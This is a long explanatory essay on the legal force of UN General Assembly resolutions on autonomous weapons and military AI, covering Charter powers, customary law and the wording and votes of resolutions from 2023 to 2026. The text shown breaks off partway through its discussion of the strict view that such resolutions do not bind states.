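# The Legal Force of UN General Assembly Resolutions on Autonomous Weapons and AI

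## What the General Assembly may do under the UN Charter

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, and each has one vote. The Assembly holds a regular session every year and sets out its conclusions in resolutions, which its members adopt by voting or by general agreement. Since 2023 it has adopted a resolution every year on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. It has also adopted several resolutions on artificial intelligence.

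The autonomous weapons texts win very large majorities. In October 2026, 163 states backed the latest one, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a news item from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on such weapons. Does a vote like that legally oblige any of those states to do anything?

The UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that created the organisation, lets the General Assembly make recommendations on many matters but binding decisions on only a few. A call for restraint on weapons is a recommendation, so the Charter does not oblige states to follow it. Lawyers disagree about whether a recommendation adopted by a large majority can acquire legal weight in some other way.

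### The power to recommend

Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter sets out the General Assembly's powers. The broadest is in Article 10, which lets the Assembly discuss anything the Charter covers and make recommendations on it to the members, the Security Council, or both. The Security Council is the fifteen-member body with primary responsibility for peace and security.

Article 11 allows the Assembly to consider principles of peace and security, including those governing disarmament and the regulation of armaments, and to make recommendations about them. A resolution on autonomous weapons clearly falls under this article. If a question of peace and security requires action, the Assembly must refer it to the Security Council.

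Article 13 is phrased as a duty, providing that the Assembly "shall initiate studies and make recommendations" for purposes that include encouraging the progressive development of international law and its codification. Codification means writing down rules that already exist, and progressive development means proposing rules where the law is thin or missing. This is the closest the Charter comes to giving the Assembly a part in making law for states, and the Assembly is still limited to studies and recommendations. Under Article 14, the Assembly may recommend measures for the peaceful adjustment of any situation it thinks likely to harm the general welfare or friendly relations among nations.

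Under Article 12, the Assembly may not make recommendations about a particular dispute or situation while the Security Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. This restriction matters a good deal in a war but has very little effect on a general subject such as autonomous weapons.

A recommendation is a resolution, or a paragraph of one, that asks states to do something without obliging them to, whatever verb it uses. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), a press summary of the Assembly's meeting on 1 December 2025, reports that the Assembly "demanded" that human control be kept over the command systems of nuclear weapons. "Demanded" is much stronger than "encouraged" or "called upon", and it may carry more political weight. But Articles 10 to 14 give the Assembly no power to demand, so the paragraph is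 still a recommendation under the Charter.

Under Article 25, UN members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council", but no article contains a similar promise about the General Assembly's recommendations.

Whether a paragraph of a Security Council or General Assembly resolution is binding depends on the power behind it and the words the body chose, not simply on which body adopted it. Öberg (2011), in *The Legal Effects of United Nations Resolutions in the Kosovo Advisory Opinion*, points out that a Council resolution can bind without resting on Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to the peace, and can also contain language that creates no obligation.

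### The power to decide

On some matters the Assembly can do more than recommend. Under Article 17 it approves the UN's budget, and members "shall" bear the organisation's expenses in the shares that the Assembly sets. A state must pay its share whether or not it voted for the budget. Under Article 19, a member loses its vote in the Assembly if its arrears equal or exceed the amount due for the previous two full years, though the Assembly may let it vote if satisfied that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control.

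The Assembly also adopts its own rules of procedure under Article 21 and sets up whatever subsidiary bodies it needs under Article 22. It elects the non-permanent members of the Security Council and votes on admitting, suspending and expelling member states.

All of these are decisions: resolutions, or paragraphs of them, that create obligations or institutions because the Charter gives the adopting body that power. (Article 18 uses the same word more loosely, for anything the Assembly settles by a vote, recommendations included, and the UN also files some of its shorter texts under the name "decision". Neither usage tells a reader whether a text binds.)

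Most of these powers concern the running of the UN itself, and the Assembly can't vote itself new ones. Öberg makes this point about Uniting for Peace, a 1950 resolution on what the Assembly may do when the Security Council fails to act. A body cannot confer a power it does not possess, so the resolution had to rest on powers the Charter had already given the Assembly.

A single resolution can contain both decisions about the Assembly's own work and recommendations to states. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on military uses of AI in which it decided to convene informal exchanges among states in Geneva. It could decide this because it was organising its own work, but no state has to attend. On the same day, in its resolution on autonomous weapons, the Assembly called upon the parties to a weapons treaty to work towards completing the elements of a possible new instrument.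 The parties are not obliged to finish quickly, or at all.

Other resolutions, which lawyers call declaratory, state or interpret law that their sponsors say already exists. A well-known example is the Assembly's 1970 declaration on the principles of international law concerning friendly relations among states. At its Cairo session, the Institut de Droit International (1987), a learned society of international lawyers, divided such resolutions into those that expressly formulate or reiterate general rules of conduct for states and those that deal with a specific situation but assume a general rule.

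The Institut listed both as types of recommendation. A declaratory resolution does not draw on any special Charter power, even if it is called a "declaration". A state that breaks a rule the resolution restates correctly has broken the law, but the rule was binding before the Assembly restated it. If the resolution misstates the law, or states a rule that is not yet law, the Charter does not make that rule binding. Arguments about declaratory texts are therefore about whether the law they claim to describe already existed.

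### From the First Committee to the plenary

Member states vote on a resolution on autonomous weapons twice, once in the First Committee and again in the full Assembly, known as the plenary. The Assembly divides its agenda among six main committees, and the First Committee handles disarmament. Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure*, every member may have a representative on each main committee, so the First Committee is open to the same states as the plenary.

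In 2025 the First Committee held a general debate, in which 156 delegations spoke, then discussions by theme, and finally the voting. In an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), the chair opens the "third and final phase" on 30 October, with action on every draft under agenda items 92 to 106.

The chair may let states explain their votes before or after voting, but a draft's proposer may not explain its vote on its own text. These explanations matter later because a state may vote yes while putting on record that it does not regard the text as a statement of law. Any state may also ask for a separate vote on part of a draft, which is useful when it supports the text as a whole but objects to one line. Drafts have preambular paragraphs, which give the reasons, and numbered operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly asks or decides.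 Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, publishes the results paragraph by paragraph. On one nuclear disarmament resolution in 2025, it recorded 132 votes for the eleventh operative paragraph and 147 for the whole resolution.

Committees decide by a simple majority of members present and voting, and abstentions do not count as votes. Committees adopt many texts without a vote because no state requests one. In 2025, however, the First Committee held recorded votes, which show how each state voted, on 49 of its 63 drafts, including the one on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the committee adopted that draft on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions.

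At that point the text was still a draft. Under the plenary rules in the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure*, the plenary normally takes no final decision on an agenda item until a committee has reported on it, and it debates the report only if a third of the members present and voting think a debate necessary. In practice it mostly votes, and the outcome is rarely in doubt. After the committee passed two drafts on military AI in November, the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) described the full Assembly as "almost certain to approve them", and the Assembly later approved both.

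The plenary adopted the autonomous weapons draft as resolution 80/57 on 1 December. The vote was 164 in favour, 6 against and 7 abstaining, according to the library entry for the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Eight more states voted yes than in committee, but eight more also took part (177 compared with 169), so the rise probably came more from attendance than from states changing their minds.

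A draft resolution may need a larger majority in the plenary than in committee. Article 18 requires two thirds of the members present and voting for important questions, which include recommendations on the maintenance of international peace and security. Where that rule applies, a draft approved in committee by 60 votes to 50 would fail in the plenary by the same vote. Resolution 80/57 received 164 of the 170 votes cast, well above the 114 needed for two thirds. The vote determines only whether the Assembly adopts the text, and under Article 18 even a unanimous vote does not make a recommendation binding.

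### Where else a legal obligation could come from

International law has sources besides the Charter, usually identified from Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal judicial organ. Under that article, the Court decides disputes between states by applying treaties, international custom and "the general principles of law recognized by civilized nations". It may also use judicial decisions and the writings of leading scholars as subsidiary means of determining the rules. Article 38 does not list General Assembly resolutions.

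General Assembly resolutions are not among the sources of law listed in Article 38(1) of the ICJ Statute, but this is only limited evidence that they lack legal force. The list is largely carried over from the 1920 statute of the ICJ's predecessor, which predates the Assembly. It also omits Security Council resolutions, some of which are binding because the Charter makes them so, and the Charter is a treaty, which is a listed source. The Assembly's budget decisions are binding for the same reason. The legal force of an Assembly resolution therefore depends on whether a listed source gives it any.

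Customary international law, which is unwritten but binds states, is the most obvious way for a recommendation on weapons to acquire legal force. Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice describes custom as "a general practice accepted as law". A custom exists when states generally act in a certain way and do so believing that the law requires or permits it. Lawyers call that belief *opinio juris*.

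Long before states wrote the rules on diplomats into a treaty in 1961, they generally refrained from arresting one another's envoys. When a government did arrest one, others protested that it had broken the law, and it was likely to offer an excuse or an apology, which it would not have needed if it had thought itself free to make the arrest. This is practice together with *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires the practice. Governments also commonly greet visiting presidents with a red carpet and a band, but a host that left out the band would be considered rude, not accused of breaking international law. Without *opinio juris*, such a practice creates no rule, however many governments follow it.

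An Assembly vote might bear on customary international law because nearly every state takes a position at once, but that position may not be a legal one. A state may vote yes because it believes the law already requires what the text describes, because it would like the law to require it one day, or because voting yes has no consequences for it.

In a 2005 *European Journal of International Law* article on the ICJ's treatment of Security Council and General Assembly resolutions, Öberg distinguished two kinds of effects. Some arise within the UN, from the powers that the Charter gives the adopting body. Others arise through general international law, where a resolution serves as evidence of a custom or helps to form one.

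Assembly resolutions can have quite strong effects within the UN. Jochen Frowein drew a similar distinction between internal and external effects, and *Effects of Resolutions by International Organizations* (1989) compares the law between the UN and its employees to domestic law. On that view, an employee can rely on a rule that the competent authority has duly issued, much as a citizen relies on a statute. In the case at issue, the Secretary-General had amended a staff rule to carry out an Assembly resolution.

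Effects through general law are harder to establish. Suppose the Assembly adopts a resolution declaring that a human being must approve every attack by an autonomous weapon. No Charter article lets the Assembly impose such a rule on armies, so a lawyer arguing that the rule is binding would have to look outside the resolution, at how states build and use these weapons, what they say when others use them, and why they voted as they did. If that evidence established a customary rule, the custom would bind states and the resolution would be part of the proof. The rule could then bind even states that voted against the resolution, as the budget does, though for a different reason.

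Legal opinion on resolutions like 80/57 falls roughly into three views. The strictest is that a recommendation has no legal force for states, however many of them vote for it. A more moderate view is that it has limited legal effects, such as a duty to consider it in good faith, but that states have no duty to comply. The most generous view is that a resolution can gain legal force through custom or interpretation, by showing what states already accept as law, helping a new rule to form, or clarifying what existing rules mean.

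## What the resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI say

In its resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI, the Assembly has mostly asked for reports, set up meetings and encouraged talks elsewhere. Where it mentions legal duties, it refers to existing law. The disagreement between the three views above would matter most if the Assembly had voted for rules of conduct, such as a ban on letting machines choose human targets, but its resolutions contain very few such rules.

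A UN resolution is one long sentence. Its subject is "The General Assembly", each preambular paragraph usually opens with a participle such as "Recalling" or "Noting", and each operative paragraph has its own main verb. To understand a paragraph, a reader needs to identify its verb, whom it addresses and what it asks for. "Encourages" is mild, "calls upon" is firmer, "urges" is firmer still, and "demands" is about the strongest verb the Assembly uses with states, though paragraphs using any of these verbs are only recommendations.

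"Decides" usually concerns the Assembly's own work, and "requests" is usually addressed to the Secretary-General. Article 98 of the Charter requires the Secretary-General to perform the functions the Assembly entrusts to that office, so a report the Assembly requests gets written, but states might do nothing when the Assembly "calls upon" them.

### The first two resolutions on autonomous weapons

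The First Committee approved the first draft on 1 November 2023, by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations press release *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The plenary adopted it as resolution 78/241 on 22 December. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports the plenary vote as 152 in favour, 4 against and 11 abstaining. Ten fewer states took part in the December vote (167, down from 177), which accounts for most of the drop in votes in favour.

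In that text the Assembly stressed the "urgent need" for the international community to address the challenges of autonomous weapons. The part with practical consequences was a request that the Secretary-General collect states' views, which they were free to withhold. According to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, the Secretary-General was to ask member and observer states about these weapons and about ways to address the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns they raise, then report to the Assembly's next session.

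Egypt's representative came closer to stating a rule, telling the committee that states must not leave decisions to kill or injure people entirely to an algorithm. The press office put a version of this line in its headline, but the Assembly did not include it in the resolution.

The Secretary-General collected the views. The Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that many governments and non-governmental organisations used their submissions to express frustration with the existing talks in Geneva. These take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its Group of Governmental Experts, which works by consensus, drafts elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, and the submissions complained that the group had made no notable progress after years of deliberation.

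The second resolution, 79/62, partly answered them. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* reports that the First Committee adopted the draft on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The plenary adopted it on 2 December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. The five additional yes votes came from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a short post on a discussion forum.

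This time the Assembly set up open informal consultations in New York in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) called them a new forum under UN auspices, and Stop Killer Robots pointed out that they would include all states for the first time. All 193 UN members could attend, whereas 128 states took part in the CCW's own conference in Geneva in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Because the consultations were informal, however, states could talk there but had no power to adopt rules.

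In resolution 79/62, the Assembly also affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons, including humanitarian, human rights and criminal law. It reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. It expressed concern about an arms race, miscalculation, and the weapons reaching armed groups and other non-state actors.

Some paragraphs were contested, even though the resolution passed by 166 votes to 3. Before adopting the whole text, the plenary voted separately on ten preambular and nine operative paragraphs, and kept all nineteen.

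### Resolution 80/57, paragraph by paragraph

Austria, Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines and seventeen other states put forward the 2025 draft, which the United Nations issued on 14 October. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025) prints it in full, with a note that the sponsors had corrected it orally. The plenary adopted that wording on 1 December as resolution 80/57, which has four operative paragraphs. Its predecessor, resolution 79/62, had at least twelve.

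In paragraph 1 the Assembly "underlines" that the concerns about autonomous weapons require a comprehensive and inclusive multilateral approach, which is a statement of opinion with no specific addressee. It then "encourages States to conduct further exchanges to that effect", which is a request to all states to continue discussions.

In paragraph 2 the Assembly "stresses the urgent need" to address these concerns in the context of the CCW, and to bring more states into that treaty. The paragraph does not require any particular state to act, and it sets no deadline. In practice, it directs the discussion back to the CCW in Geneva, after a year in which separate consultations took place in New York.

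The firmest verb addressed to states is in paragraph 3, where the Assembly "calls upon" the parties to the CCW to work towards completing the set of elements that the Group of Governmental Experts is developing for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". This is far from a treaty. The Assembly asks the parties only to work towards completing elements that might later be used to write an instrument, and negotiations on it lie in the future. The word "instrument" could mean a new treaty protocol, which would bind the states that join it, or a political declaration, which would bind nobody.

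Stop Killer Robots (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not reflect the wish of most states to launch negotiations urgently on a legally binding instrument. The campaign noted that in September 2025, in a joint statement to the expert group, 42 states had asked it to start negotiating an instrument from its "rolling text", the chair's running draft. This is a campaign's judgement and it wanted more than most diplomats thought they could get, but on the wording it is right. (In November 2026 the CCW's parties did agree to begin drafting an instrument over the following two years, though, as The Brussels Times reported, the deal fell well short of the binding ban that many states wanted.)

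Paragraph 4 is the only operative paragraph with an assured result. In it, the Assembly "decides" to put lethal autonomous weapons on the provisional agenda of its next session, which gave the First Committee another item in the autumn of 2026.

Most of the resolution's legal content is in the preamble. In the sixth paragraph, the Assembly reaffirms that any weapon, including an autonomous weapons system, "must not be used" if it cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, which limits the means and methods of war and protects civilians. This is the only "must not" in the resolution, and readers who see it quoted in the news could easily mistake it for a ban on autonomous weapons.

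The rule that the Assembly reaffirmed in December 2025 depends on a test that the Assembly does not carry out. Suppose a navy has a system that can tell a warship from a fishing boat in open water, and an army wants to use the same system in a town, where it cannot tell soldiers from civilians. The navy may be able to use it lawfully, but the army would break the law. The army's use would have been illegal before the resolution too, so "reaffirming" is accurate. The Assembly named no system that fails the test and gave no method for applying it, so a state that believes its own weapons pass could vote for the resolution without changing anything.

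The eleventh preambular paragraph is softer. In it the Assembly stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force" because someone has to answer for what happens and states have to comply with international law. Everyone in the debate accepts that humans should have a role, but they disagree about what it should be. The phrase covers both an officer who approves every target and one who switches a system on in the morning and collects it in the evening, which is probably why it could attract so many votes.

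Three other details in the preamble show how carefully the drafters balanced it:

- The Assembly "notes" the Secretary-General's calls for negotiations on a legally binding instrument, built on two tiers, with prohibitions on some weapons and regulation of others. To note a proposal is to record that it exists. The words "legally binding" appear nowhere else in the text.
- It recognises that new technologies could in certain circumstances help to protect civilians better. States that oppose a ban often make this argument, and it sits one paragraph above the "must not".
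- It affirms that international law applies, as in 2024, but the list of examples now consists of the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law. Criminal law has gone from the list. Since the list begins with "including", this changes nothing about whether criminal law applies.

The Assembly also noted "with appreciation" the consultations held in New York during 2025, and did not schedule any more.

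The United Nations library catalogue lists Russia and China as additional sponsors of the resolution. This is almost certainly an error, because Russia voted against the text and China abstained.

### The vote of October 2026

In October 2026, 163 states voted for that year's draft in the First Committee, seven more than a year earlier. The committee's totals in favour from 2023 to 2026 were 164, 161, 156 and 163, so support has stayed very high since the start, and the latest rise does not show that it is growing. The plenary totals for the first three texts were 152, 166 and 164, and they mostly move with attendance.

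The number of yes votes also doesn't measure how strong a text is. Widely supported texts may even be weaker, since sponsors who want more votes can soften a verb or move a sentence into the preamble. The October vote was only the committee's. The plenary voted on each of the three earlier texts in December.

### AI in the military domain

A separate pair of resolutions, titled "Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security", covers the many ways armies use AI besides weapons that pick their own targets. For example, software may sort drone footage, plan supply routes or suggest targets to an officer who then decides.

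The plenary adopted the first, resolution 79/239, on 24 December 2024, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions. It largely follows the pattern of the first text on autonomous weapons. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI, encouraged states to address its opportunities and risks, and asked the Secretary-General to gather their views and report back, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons. Resolution 80/57 takes note of resolution 79/239 and refers to "complementarity" between the two sets of discussions, meaning that neither should duplicate or undercut the other.

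The plenary adopted the second resolution, 80/58, on 1 December 2025, straight after resolution 80/57. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, the most votes in favour that any of these texts has received in the plenary. The Assembly decided to convene the informal exchanges in Geneva mentioned in the previous section. According to the United Nations summary, states were to discuss the conclusions in the Secretary-General's report, "existing and emerging normative proposals" (proposals for rules) and the next steps. The Assembly did not propose any rules itself.

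In the First Committee, South Korea's delegate described a "step by step process" and looked forward to "fruitful exchanges next year", according to the United Nations transcript. The steps are a request for views, then a report, then a meeting about the report.

The US delegation said the resolution risked starting down a path towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association. This objection makes more sense as a prediction about where talks would lead than as a reading of the text, because the Assembly decided only to hold conversations.

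### The demand about nuclear command systems

The strongest verb in these resolutions appears in a third kind of text, on the risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. A government would use these systems to detect an attack, reach a decision and transmit a launch order. The Assembly had not addressed the risk before 2025, according to the Arms Control Association. *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a compilation of documents about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, includes the operative paragraphs.

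In the first, the Assembly "demands" that, until states eliminate all nuclear weapons, human control and oversight "is maintained" over these systems, including those that integrate AI. Unusually for a demand, it does not specify who must maintain control, though only states with nuclear weapons could comply. The word "maintained" also implies that humans are already in control, so the Assembly is asking those states to keep them in control.

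The second paragraph does address particular states. The Assembly "urges" any nuclear-weapon state without a published national policy on the matter to adopt and publish one. The policy should affirm that humans will keep control and oversight of command systems that include AI, and that such systems will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. This is the most specific request to states in any of the texts. The same paragraph then asks them to inform relevant forums about the measures "voluntarily" and "without prejudice to national security", so a government that prefers not to share this information can rely on either phrase.

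In the third paragraph the Assembly stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and in the fourth it puts the subject on the agenda for 2026.

The United Nations reported the plenary vote on 1 December as 118 in favour, 9 against and 44 abstaining. *NPT Briefing Book 2026* prints these figures under the heading "First Committee Resolution", but they are not the committee's own count from November.

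About 69 per cent of the participating states voted yes, compared with 93 per cent for resolution 80/57 on the same day. The nine that voted no included France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, four of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nuclear disarmament divides the Assembly whatever the wording, and a resolution supporting the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons passed that day by 119 votes to 45. A gentler verb in the first paragraph might have gained some votes, but not nearly enough to match the 164 for resolution 80/57.

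### The six adopted texts compared

The table lists the resolutions that the Assembly adopted from 2023 to 2025, with votes in the order for, against, abstaining. Each of the 2025 texts on autonomous and nuclear systems also includes a routine decision to return to the subject, which the column of verbs omits.

| Text | First Committee | Plenary | Firmest verb and its target | Step set in motion |
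|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, autonomous weapons | 1 Nov 2023: 164–5–8 | 22 Dec 2023: 152–4–11 | "Requests" (Secretary-General) | Report on states' views |
| 79/62, autonomous weapons | 5 Nov 2024: 161–3–13 | 2 Dec 2024: 166–3–15 | "Decides" (the Assembly's own meetings) | Consultations in New York, 2025 |
| 79/239, military AI | Approved Nov 2024 | 24 Dec 2024: 159–2–5 | "Requests" (Secretary-General) | Report on states' views |
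| 80/57, autonomous weapons | 6 Nov 2025: 156–5–8 | 1 Dec 2025: 164–6–7 | "Calls upon" (CCW parties) | Agenda item for 2026 |
| 80/58, military AI | Approved Nov 2025 | 1 Dec 2025: 167–5–5 | "Decides" (the Assembly's own meetings) | Informal exchanges in Geneva |
| Draft L.56, AI in nuclear command | Approved Nov 2025 | 1 Dec 2025: 118–9–44 | "Demands" (no target named) | Agenda item for 2026 |

### What the texts leave out

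The Assembly did not declare autonomous weapons unlawful as a class in any of these six texts. It has made stronger legal claims in other resolutions from the same committee. In December 2024 it affirmed "the obligation" of parties to the Outer Space Treaty not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which the treaty already contains. In December 2025, in a resolution that 50 states opposed, it declared that keeping the arms race out of space "should become" a generally recognised international obligation. Although "should become" implies that the obligation does not exist yet, the resolution does name one, and the Assembly has not gone that far on autonomous weapons.

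The General Assembly has not defined autonomous weapons. Resolution 80/57 uses "lethal" in its title but not in most of its paragraphs, and it does not explain how much a machine must do on its own to count as autonomous. Two states can therefore vote for the same paragraph with different weapons in mind. One might think it covers drones that search for and attack people, while the other thinks it covers none of the weapons it has.

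The Assembly also did not ask states to stop developing, buying or using these weapons while the talks continue, or tell them to open negotiations on a treaty. After the record vote of 2024, Human Rights Watch urged governments to begin such negotiations.

Campaigners object most to the omission of human control from the resolution on autonomous weapons. The Assembly stressed the importance of "the role of humans" for these weapons, though on the same morning it demanded "human control and oversight" for nuclear command systems.

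## The view that the resolutions do not bind states

On the strictest of the three views, the firmer wording on nuclear command systems makes no legal difference, because a state that ignores a recommendation breaks no law.

The simplest argument for this view is that the Charter calls the Assembly's resolutions on weapons "recommendations", which states are free to reject. The drafters wrote obligations into the articles on the UN's budget and the Security Council's decisions, but not into those on the Assembly's views about weapons. The omission was deliberate, since in 1945 one delegation proposed letting the Assembly make law and the others voted the proposal down.

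### The vote at San Francisco

When governments negotiated the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945, the Philippine delegation proposed amending the draft, known as the Dumbarton Oaks proposals, to give the General Assembly "the legislative authority to enact rules of international law" (United Nations Conference on International Organization, *Proposed Amendments to the Dumbarton Oaks Proposals*, 1945). A rule adopted by the Assembly would have bound every member once a majority of the Security Council approved it, or after thirty days if the Council did not act.

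So the Council would have had to act to stop a rule, and another amendment in the same set would have prevented any single permanent member from blocking the Council's decisions. Russia voted against resolution 80/57 in December 2025. Under the Philippine scheme, if the Assembly had enacted a ban on some class of autonomous weapons by the same margin as that resolution, the ban would have bound Russia a month later unless the Council had voted it down.

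The proposal lost by 26 votes to 1, as Falk (1966) reports in *On the Quasi-Legislative Competence of the General Assembly*. The United Nations (1955) index to the conference's documents dates the committee's meeting to 21 May. It also shows that on 16 May the committee rejected a proposal to have the Assembly approve the Security Council's actions, and on 24 May it rejected one to add the drafting of general conventions to the Assembly's tasks. The American Historical Association's *Building a Workable Peace* (1946), from a pamphlet series for American soldiers, called the Assembly "a sort of world legislature" without "lawmaking power over the nations".

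Lawyers interpreting a treaty normally give its text more weight than its drafting history, but here the two agree. Even Falk, who thought the Assembly had in practice acquired a limited power to make law, conceded that its resolutions are not binding if the drafters' intent is decisive. But the delegates rejected only a power to enact rules, and did not vote on whether a resolution might help to prove a rule that states had come to accept in some other way.

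The defeat of 24 May is also a reason not to read too much into these votes. The committee refused to list the drafting of conventions among the Assembly's tasks, but in 1948 the Assembly adopted the text of the Genocide Convention, which bound the states that chose to join it.

### The South West Africa judgment

The ICJ itself stated the strict view in 1966, in a case about South West Africa (now Namibia), a former German colony that South Africa governed under a 1920 mandate from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The mandate required South Africa to promote the inhabitants' well-being and social progress "to the utmost" and to report every year to the League's Council. After the League dissolved, South Africa argued that the mandate had lapsed, or at least that it no longer had to report to anyone. Meanwhile it applied apartheid in the territory.

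Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League of Nations, sued South Africa in November 1960. They claimed that apartheid breached the mandate, and that South Africa had to end it in the territory and submit to the General Assembly's supervision (International Court of Justice, *South West Africa Cases*, 1966). A judgment in their favour would have bound South Africa, which no Assembly resolution on apartheid could do. Their case relied partly on "currently accepted international standards", which they found partly in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, an Assembly resolution of 1948.

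South Africa replied that a court needs proof of disputed facts. *South West Africa And The International Court* (2023) summarises its argument that judges could not accept allegations "on the mere say-so of majorities in a political body" and had to base legal conclusions on established principles of law. The argument was self-serving but had some merit, because delegates who vote to condemn a government have not heard witnesses and may be voting with their allies.

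The Court had found in 1962 that it had jurisdiction, but on 18 July 1966 it rejected the claims without ruling on apartheid. It held that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest of their own in how South Africa treated the territory's inhabitants. *The South West Africa Cases*, a law review note, describes the dismissal as surprising. The fourteen judges split evenly, and the President, Sir Percy Spender, decided the case with his casting vote.

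The passage on Assembly resolutions, in paragraph 98, answers a fairly narrow point. The two states had argued that League members needed a right to sue because a state running a mandate could block any decision of the League's Council. Some of the UN trusteeship agreements that replaced the mandates gave no such right. The two states said this was because the UN voted by majority, so no single state could block a resolution.

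The Court replied that the change of voting rule made no difference. Decisions of the League's Council were binding but needed the concurrence of the state running the mandate, whereas Assembly resolutions did not need that state's concurrence but were "not binding, but only recommendatory in character". Under either system, the organisation could not force the state to comply through its ordinary procedures. The Court accepted that the persuasive force of Assembly resolutions could be very considerable, but said that this force "operates on the political not the legal level".

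On this view, 164 votes for a resolution on autonomous weapons may embarrass a government or make its weapons harder to sell, but they do not put it in breach of the law.

The wording plainly supports this view, but the Court used it in reaching a conclusion about who may sue, and decided the case by the narrowest possible vote. It also left undecided whether the Declaration of Human Rights had helped to make apartheid unlawful, which would have been a much harder test of the strict view. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons (a non-binding answer to a legal question from a UN body), the Court still started from the premise that Assembly resolutions are not binding, though it added that they may sometimes have normative value.

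The judgment was unpopular. At a meeting of what is now the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), Indonesia's delegate called it "unfortunate". One delegation wanted a study of whether the Assembly was competent to end the mandate and supervise the territory directly, so even critics of the judgment did not take that power for granted.

Later in 1966, according to *Namibia* (1972), the Assembly decided in resolution 2145 to terminate the mandate and take over responsibility for the territory until independence. This precedent is awkward for the strict view because the Assembly plainly meant to do more than recommend. Defenders of that view can answer that any such power came from the UN's supervision of this one mandate, and that the Assembly does not supervise any state's arsenal.

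### What states agree to when they vote yes

The argument from consent holds that international law binds states because they have agreed to it. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the ICJ's predecessor held that the rules binding on states "emanate from their own free will", expressed in treaties or in usages generally accepted as law. By joining the UN, states agreed to a Charter under which the Assembly makes recommendations. A diplomat who votes yes in the First Committee is therefore agreeing that the Assembly should recommend something. If a court later read that vote as acceptance of a duty, it would hold the government to an obligation it was never asked to accept.

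Governments that want to bind themselves typically sign a treaty and then ratify it, often after their parliaments have debated it. A vote in the First Committee involves none of these steps.

Dewey (1987) made this argument in *A World Court Decision Allows the United Nations to Impose Laws*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. The paper criticizes the ICJ's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, which treated states' consent to certain resolutions as an expression of *opinio juris*. According to Dewey, US delegates often voted reluctantly for resolutions that partly conflicted with US policy, and usually explained that they rejected those parts and any legal effect. If such votes could count against the United States, Dewey argued, it would have to make sure that every line of a resolution matched its policy before supporting it.

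Dewey overstated the ruling, since *opinio juris* without state practice does not create custom. But the point about incentives is good and applies directly to autonomous weapons. Resolution 80/57 won 164 votes partly because voting yes committed states to so little. If a yes vote had meant accepting a legal duty, some of those governments would probably have abstained or held out for even softer wording.

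Dewey also reports that governments of every bloc took this position. In 1974, western, Third World and communist states all criticised a text before the Assembly's legal committee suggesting that the ICJ take Assembly resolutions into account. Dewey does not mention that the Assembly adopted resolution 3232 that November, with a preambular paragraph recognising that its resolutions may reflect the development of international law and that the Court may take them into consideration to that extent. The objections show that many states did not want their votes to make law, but the same states still let the Court consider those votes as evidence.

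Falk, an American professor who had been one of the lawyers for Ethiopia and Liberia, attacked the theory itself. He thought the basis of international obligation was moving from consent to consensus. In his view, states had become too dependent on one another to let one government hold out against overriding agreement among the rest. Yet he accepted that a two-thirds majority was not enough to make law if the United States or the Soviet Union was in the minority. Russia opposed resolution 80/57 and China abstained, so the resolution would have difficulty meeting even this more generous test.

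The consent argument has a weakness because it depends on what each government meant by its vote, and many governments never explain their votes. If a government votes yes and tells the committee that the law already requires human control over every attack, the argument gives no reason to disregard that statement. Consent also cannot fully explain why international law binds states, because customary law binds states that never voted on it, including states that did not exist when it formed.

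### Why stronger verbs change nothing

Defenders of the strict view argue that the General Assembly cannot gain the power to bind states by using stronger language in its resolutions. Similarly, if a residents' association votes that the city "must" close a street to traffic, the city may well do it, but the vote gives the association no power over roads. *International Legislation*, an encyclopedia article, describes binding enactments of international organisations as ones made "under the authority granted by the constituent instruments", which means the authority has to exist before the enactment.

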